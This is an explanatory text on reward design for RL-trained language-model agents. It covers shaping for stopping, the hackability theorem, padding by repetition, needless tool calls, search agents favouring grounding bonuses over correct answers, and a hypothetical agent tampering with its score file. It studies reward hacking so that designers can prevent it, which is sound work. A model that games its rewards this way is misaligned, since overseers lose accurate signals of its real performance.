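Potentials can also simplify the decision to stop. In Russo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces*, an agent makes measurements to locate something unknown, such as the point with the most copper in the soil. It should answer correctly with as few measurements as possible. Each measurement costs 1 point, and stopping earns λr, where r is the probability that the agent's best answer is close enough to the truth and λ is the weight on being right. The stopping formula for the value V therefore becomes

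V = max { λr, −1 + E[V′] },

where V′ is the value after one more measurement. Russo and colleagues train a network with one output for each of the two terms.

Both outputs can contain errors, and the difference between them is often small. Suppose λ is 50 and the agent is 80% sure of its answer. Stopping is worth 40 points. If one more measurement would raise its confidence to 84% on average, measuring once more and then stopping is worth 42 − 1 = 41 points. An error of 5% in either estimate is about 2 points, which is enough to reverse the decision because the two options differ by only 1 point.

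Suppose the designer now takes λr as the potential and sets it to zero when the agent stops. Stopping earns λr and the shaping reward subtracts λr, so the value of stopping is exactly zero in every state and no network has to learn it. Another measurement earns λ times the increase in confidence, minus 1. In the example, that is 50 × 0.04 − 1 = 1 point, so the agent continues. If the measurement raised confidence by only one percentage point, it would earn −0.5, and the agent would stop unless it expected later measurements to make up the loss. The best stopping point is the same as before, but the agent only has to estimate whether the value of continuing is above zero.

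The designer needs a good estimate of r to do this. During training, Russo and colleagues estimate the reward for stopping by sampling answers from another network and counting how many are close enough to the truth. That network improves as it trains, so a potential built on it would change too, and the shaping would have to subtract the same estimate it had added earlier.

The same method can reward partial progress in a software task. Suppose an agent gets 1 point whenever it makes a failing test pass. If it fixes three tests, breaks one and fixes it again, it earns 4 points for three passing tests. If the potential is instead the number of passing tests, with no discounting, the agent loses a point when it breaks the test and ends up with 3. To leave the decision to submit unchanged, the designer must subtract those 3 points at submission and let the task's own reward determine what three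 passing tests are worth. If the agent keeps the points when it submits, it risks losing some of them by continuing to work. An edit that is equally likely to fix one more test or break two would lose it half a point on average, so it would rather submit, even if the designer only cares about getting all the tests to pass.

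## How do trained policies exploit gradual rewards?

A gradual reward gives the training algorithm something to improve at almost every step, even when a higher score brings the task no closer to completion. A model that can't solve a problem can still write more text, call more tools or make its answer look better supported. If any of these raises the reward, training makes it more common. The agent usually ends up running too long because continuing raises its reward, like the simulated robots that stood still to collect a survival bonus. But an agent can also get so much from side rewards that it stops looking for the right answer.

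### Why there is nearly always something to exploit

Suppose a designer cares only about correct answers, worth 1 point each, but adds 0.1 points per citation to encourage research. A policy that answers 80% of questions correctly and gives one citation per answer earns an average of 0.90 points per question. A policy that answers only 75% correctly but gives three citations per answer earns 1.05, so training favours it even though it is less accurate.

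If the bonus is cut to 0.01 points per citation, the first policy earns more than the second (0.81 versus 0.78). But a policy that answers 79% of questions correctly with three citations would earn 0.82, so training would still favor a slightly less accurate policy.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. If the agent can use any policy, including randomized ones, a pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all policies in the same order, or if one gives every policy the same return and so can't guide training.

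A policy's expected return is found by multiplying how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, by the reward for that action, and adding the results. If two reward functions weight these events differently, a small change in policy can make some events more frequent and others less, raising the return under one function while lowering it under the other. Potential-based shaping avoids this conflict if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, because the ranking of policies then stays the same.

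The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it or how much damage it would do. If the agent could choose only from a finite list of policies, some pairs of different reward functions would be safe. The theorem also applies to rewards that jump at a threshold, but in practice a gradual reward is often easier to exploit, because the agent gets some reward for the first small step in the wrong direction. When the reward jumps, the agent has to reach the threshold by chance before training can reinforce the behaviour.

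### Padding wrong answers

In the preprint *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (February 2025), Yeo, Tong and colleagues tried to control how long a model reasons. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, after it had learned from a stronger model's long solutions. When the only reward was 1 for a correct answer, the model's answers grew until many exceeded the limit of 14,336 tokens, and training accuracy fell, at one point to nearly zero.

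Their remedy was a reward that depends on length in opposite ways for right and wrong answers. A right answer earns more if it is short, which discourages wasted text. A wrong answer loses more if it is short, which should encourage the model to think longer about problems it is failing to solve. For an answer of length L and a limit M, the reward is

r_end + ½(r_start − r_end)(1 + cos(πL/M)),

where r_start is the reward at length zero and r_end is the value it approaches at the limit. (The formula in the paper's appendix, read with the arguments in the order the main text gives them, swaps these two values and so contradicts the paper's own definitions.) In the main experiments, the reward for a right answer falls from 2 to 1 as the answer gets longer, and the reward for a wrong one rises from −10 to 0. An answer that reaches the limit gets −10.

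| Length in tokens | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 14,336 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 | −10.00 | −10.00 |

This reward made both answer length and training accuracy much steadier, and the model did better on the benchmarks. But it also rewards unhelpful text when the model's answer is uncertain. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right and more writing won't change that. Its expected reward is −1.75 at 7,168 tokens and 0.5 just before the limit, so padding gains it 2.25 points. If its chance is only 10%, the gain is 4.45 points. Padding raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 10/11, or about 91%.

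The abrupt drop in reward at the token limit discourages padding somewhat. If a model has a 50% chance of being right after 10,752 tokens, its expected reward for stopping there is −0.16. Continuing almost to the limit is better only if the risk of running over is below about 6%. When the answer is uncertain, the best policy is therefore to pad it and stop a safe distance before the limit.

Yeo and colleagues found that, with enough training, the model started to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer approaches. The pressure to write longer answers was strongest when training accuracy was low, as expected from the arithmetic. Yeo and colleagues don't report how often answers contained repetition.

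A repetition penalty subtracted 0.05 points for every token in a 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the same answer. The reward for a wrong answer rises by at most about 0.001 points per token, so copying a long passage loses more than 40 times as many points as the extra length gains. With this penalty, the model wrote shorter answers and scored higher on the benchmarks. However, the penalty applies only to exact copies, so a model could still repeat itself freely by changing at least one token in every 40.

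Answer length is also sensitive to the reward schedule in other settings. When the reward for a right answer rose with length from 0 to 10, instead of falling, answers grew explosively. The model finished within the limit less often and did worse on the benchmarks. When Yeo and colleagues raised the reward for right answers but kept the penalties for wrong ones, answers became shorter. They suggest that the ratio of the two rewards determines how confident the model must be before it answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 91% threshold for padding is the same in these versions. Training systems often rescale rewards, which would shrink the length-dependent part when the reward for being right is larger.

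The same experiments also produced a form of giving up early. Yeo and colleagues discounted the repetition penalty and the reward for the answer separately. Discounting the penalty helped, probably because it concentrated the blame on the tokens near the repetition. Discounting the answer's reward did harm:

| Discount factor for the answer's reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
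|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 57.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.999 | 55.2% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% |

The repetition penalty had a discount factor of 0.99 in all three trained versions. At the lowest discount factor for the answer's reward, a token written 1,000 tokens before the end receives only about 0.004% of that reward, so the model learns little about the value of early work that helps only much later. The model trained with this setting still produced long answers, but it switched approaches more often and gave up too soon on any that didn't lead straight to an answer.

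### Tool calls nobody needs

An agent that uses tools can pad its work with unnecessary calls. In the August 2026 preprint *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions using calculators, property predictors and database lookups. Each question comes with a reference list of the calls it needs, 3.15 on average. At every turn, the agent either calls a tool or answers, and the episode ends when it answers or has made 16 calls.

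One version of the reward measured only recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments. Extra calls didn't lower the reward, and neither did failing to answer. An agent that wasn't sure it had made every reference call could therefore only gain from making another call, so under the stopping rule it had no reason to stop.

The other versions added precision, the share of the agent's calls that are on the reference list. They combined precision and recall into an F1 score, which is

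F1 = 2m / (n + g),

where m is the number of matching calls, n is the number of calls the agent made and g is the number on the reference list. If a question needs three calls and the agent makes exactly those, F1 is 1. After 15 needless calls, it drops to 6/21, or 0.29, while recall stays at 100%.

The table compares the recall reward with the F1 reward that checked both tool names and arguments. Dariani and colleagues trained a model with each reward for 100 steps, without first showing it any worked examples. The last two columns measure whether the model chose the right tools.

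| Reward | Calls per question | Repeated calls | Episodes out of budget | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97.0% | 19.7% | 98.3% |
| F1 | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0% | 94.3% | 90.0% |

Two other rewards with a precision term led to averages of 3.13 and 3.16 calls, and again no episodes ran out of budget. The result comes from a single benchmark, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The paper doesn't explain why the average of 18.33 calls exceeds the budget of 16. The reported precision and recall imply about 15.7 scored calls per question, so the 18.33 average may include calls that the scoring ignored.

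The precision term stopped the needless calls, but it can also make an agent stop too early. Another call raises the expected F1 only if its probability of matching a remaining reference call is more than half the current F1. Suppose the agent has made two of three reference calls and no others, which gives an F1 of 0.8. Another call then raises the expected F1 only if it is more than 40% likely to be right. But if the question can't be answered without the third call, even a 30% chance may be worth taking, and stopping would be premature.

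Recall did fall, from 98.3% to 90.0%, although this comparison can't show whether the agent stopped for that reason. The drop was smaller when Dariani and colleagues first trained the same model on worked examples and then used the F1 reward, which gave 95.2% recall and 96.3% precision. A model that has learned which tool to use next can make the final call with more confidence.

A high F1 reward doesn't guarantee a correct final answer, because the reward ignores the answer. In a second model, with 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning after the worked examples raised the F1 score for choosing tools from 94.8% to 95.9%, but the share of correct answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. This is what one would expect when a model can increase its reward without getting better at the task. However, the drop is only 11 questions out of 200, and two other models improved on both measures.

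Rewarding the answer as well didn't solve the problem. Dariani and colleagues gave credit when the final answer contained the exact values the tools returned. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1% of the right value. The reward therefore often penalized harmless rounding, and training was less stable with it than with any other version that had a precision term.

### A better score with worse answers

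An agent can also earn partial credit for looking thorough. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a single-author book from July 2026, describes such a failure in a search agent with 4 billion parameters. The agent answered factual questions by searching Wikipedia, and its reward was the sum of five parts:

- token F1, the partial credit for shared words
- a bonus for grounding, meaning that the words of the answer appear in the retrieved passages
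- a penalty for the number of tool calls
- a penalty for similar or repeated queries
- a penalty for malformed tool calls

At step 500, the agent answered an average of 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but its exact-match score had fallen to 19.9%. Its grounding score was about 88%, and it made about one search per question. At step 1,302, its answers grew so long that they exceeded the limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

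A gradual reward can make an agent stop searching early, as an invented example shows. Suppose the agent earns its token F1, plus 0.3 times its grounding score, minus 0.05 per search. With one search, its average F1 is 0.30, and copying from the one page it found gives a grounding score of 0.9. With three searches, its F1 rises to 0.38, but its grounding score falls to 0.6 because an answer that combines several pages matches them less closely. The agent therefore earns 0.52 with one search and only 0.41 with three, even though the extra searches improve its F1.

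| Strategy | Token F1 | Side rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 0.30 | 0.27 − 0.05 = 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Three searches | 0.38 | 0.18 − 0.15 = 0.03 | 0.41 |

The agent earns more reward by stopping after one search, even though its answers are worse. This may have happened to Verma's agent, but the evidence is inconsistent. He reports about one search per question at step 1,000 in his table, but writes in the text that the agent learned to search a lot to collect side rewards.

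In a separate run without the side rewards, using only token F1, the agent made many needless searches and training collapsed, so Verma stopped the run at about step 600. The penalties had apparently been restraining the agent. Jayadas and colleagues' smaller search agent didn't have this problem with token F1. The two projects used different models, turn limits and training settings, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

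The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain. Many of Verma's early tests used only about 36 questions per dataset, and he calculates a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for each. Averaging over several datasets reduces that margin, but some of the seven-point drop could still be noise.

### Paying side rewards only for correct answers

Verma's main remedy was to make the side rewards depend on a correct answer. He replaced the plain sum with

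F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × S,

where S is the sum of the side rewards and penalties, and σ is the logistic function. The factor in front of S, called a *gate*, is 0 for an answer with no correct words, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing for being well grounded.

If we treat the average scores in the invented example as scores for single answers, the gate reverses the agent's choice. One search now earns 0.30 + 0.17 × 0.22 = 0.34 points, and three searches earn 0.38 + 0.23 × 0.03 = 0.39. The agent continues searching because the side rewards no longer outweigh the gain from a better answer.

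Verma prefers this smooth gate to one that opens only for fully correct answers, partly because the smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable. GRPO doesn't need the reward's slope, so differentiability isn't an advantage there. A smooth gate can still help GRPO rank nearly correct answers by giving them different rewards.

If the same gate also multiplies the penalties, a completely wrong answer receives no penalty, even after ten needless searches, because its gate is zero. The agent then has no incentive to limit its searches on questions it is likely to get wrong. Large penalties can also make a right answer score lower than a wrong one. A perfect answer receives 1 + 0.73S, where S is the bonuses minus the penalties, so its reward is negative when S is below about −1.37, while a completely wrong answer always receives 0. A designer can avoid both problems by applying the gate only to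 bonuses, so that penalties apply to every answer.

There is little evidence that the gate works. Verma reports that an agent trained without it did worse, but he gives no figure in his summary of that comparison. The ungated agent also didn't collapse in this later run, so the plain sum may not fully explain the earlier collapse. His best gated agent averaged 30.8% in one test with 500 questions per dataset and 23.1% in another, and he hasn't established which figure is right. This gap is larger than the accuracy drop that led him to introduce the gate.

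### What a cap changes

Gating a tool-call bonus on correctness doesn't prevent an agent from making unnecessary calls. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a correct answer, plus 0.01 points for each tool call if the answer is correct. An agent that is sure of the answer after five calls can earn another 0.25 points by making 25 more. Capping the bonus at 30 calls, for example, limits the total bonus to 0.30 points.

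The cap also changes the agent's incentive after the thirtieth call. Suppose each call has a step penalty of 0.004 points. An agent that is certain of its answer gains a net 0.006 points per call up to the thirtieth, and loses 0.004 on each call after that. Its best policy is therefore to make exactly 30 calls, even if the question needs only five. An agent with less than a 40% chance of being right has no reason to make extra calls, because its expected bonus per call is below the step penalty.

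The cap could also cause premature termination, but only when the agent is making slow progress. After 30 calls, a correct answer is worth 1.3 points, so another call is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than about 0.3 percentage points. If progress on a hard question is slower than that, the agent will stop at 30 calls, even though a designer who doesn't mind extra calls would want it to continue.

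An experimenter could check for this with the retraining test, by moving the cap and seeing whether the most common number of calls moves with it. The average number of calls can't show this, because an average of 30 could mean that half the episodes ended after 10 calls and half after 50. The chemistry agents are only a crude example of many episodes ending at a limit, because 97% of their episodes with the recall reward ended when the budget ran out, not when the agents chose to stop.

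A hard limit on calls prevents endless padding, but it can cut off useful work. Verma's search agent often failed questions that required several linked facts because it ran out of turns. When he raised the limit to four turns, accuracy on these questions rose by about 15 percentage points. Training continued after the change, so the higher limit may not account for the whole gain.

Capping the total reward doesn't remove the incentive to cheat either. The chemistry agent's recall reward had a maximum, and the agent earned nearly all of it by calling almost everything. A cap prevents an agent from earning unlimited reward with the same trick, but it doesn't make honest work the easiest way to reach the maximum.

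Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point and loses 0.01 for each step. Honest work takes ten steps and leaves it with 0.90 points, while tampering with the file that records its score takes one step and leaves it with 0.99. The designer can deter tampering with an expected penalty of more than 0.09 points. If the system detects tampering half the time, the penalty for each detected case must exceed 0.18 points. Ma and colleagues apply the same logic in their reward for writing verified programs, which scores an altered specification below any honest attempt.

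### Introducing rewards in stages

Gating side rewards on correctness fails when a model is almost never right, because it then almost never receives them. Most GRPO groups then contain only failures with the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. A designer may therefore want to reward partial progress early in training and require success later.

Verma recommends something similar for agents that fill in web forms, and divides the rewards into three classes. Rewards for valid tool calls and penalties for unsafe actions or loops apply in every episode. Rewards for progress apply when a program confirms a useful change, such as a field now containing the correct value, so the agent can't earn them by clicking on the field repeatedly. Rewards for efficiency apply only after success or confirmed progress, because otherwise an agent could collect them by quitting early. This condition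 can be lenient at first and become strict once the model succeeds some of the time.

He treats rewards for correct formatting in a similar way. These rewards can reach their maximum while accuracy stays near zero, because a model learns to format an answer long before it learns to find one. He recommends giving them only when the answer is correct and reducing them to zero once about 95% of outputs are well formed. But if a model often fails to answer at all, requiring a correct answer removes a useful incentive, such as the one that helped Jayadas and colleagues' search agents finish their runs.

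Worked examples can replace the first stage. Dariani and colleagues' model learned the sequence of calls from reference solutions before it received any reward. The untrained model answered 54.0% of questions correctly. Training with the F1 reward alone raised this to 60.0%, training on the examples alone raised it to 65.5%, and training on the examples and then with the reward raised it to 68.5%. Most of the improvement from the combined training therefore came from the examples.

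Changing stages has the same risks as fading a bonus. The agent may still need the earlier reward, as in Montezuma's Revenge, or it may have already learned to always stop at partial progress.

The training reward is a poor guide to when to switch because it also rises when the agent exploits it. A large enough test on held-out questions is more reliable. At an accuracy near 50%, a 500-question test has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, and the difference between two such tests has a margin of about 6.2 points. A drop as large as the one in Verma's search agent would be barely detectable.
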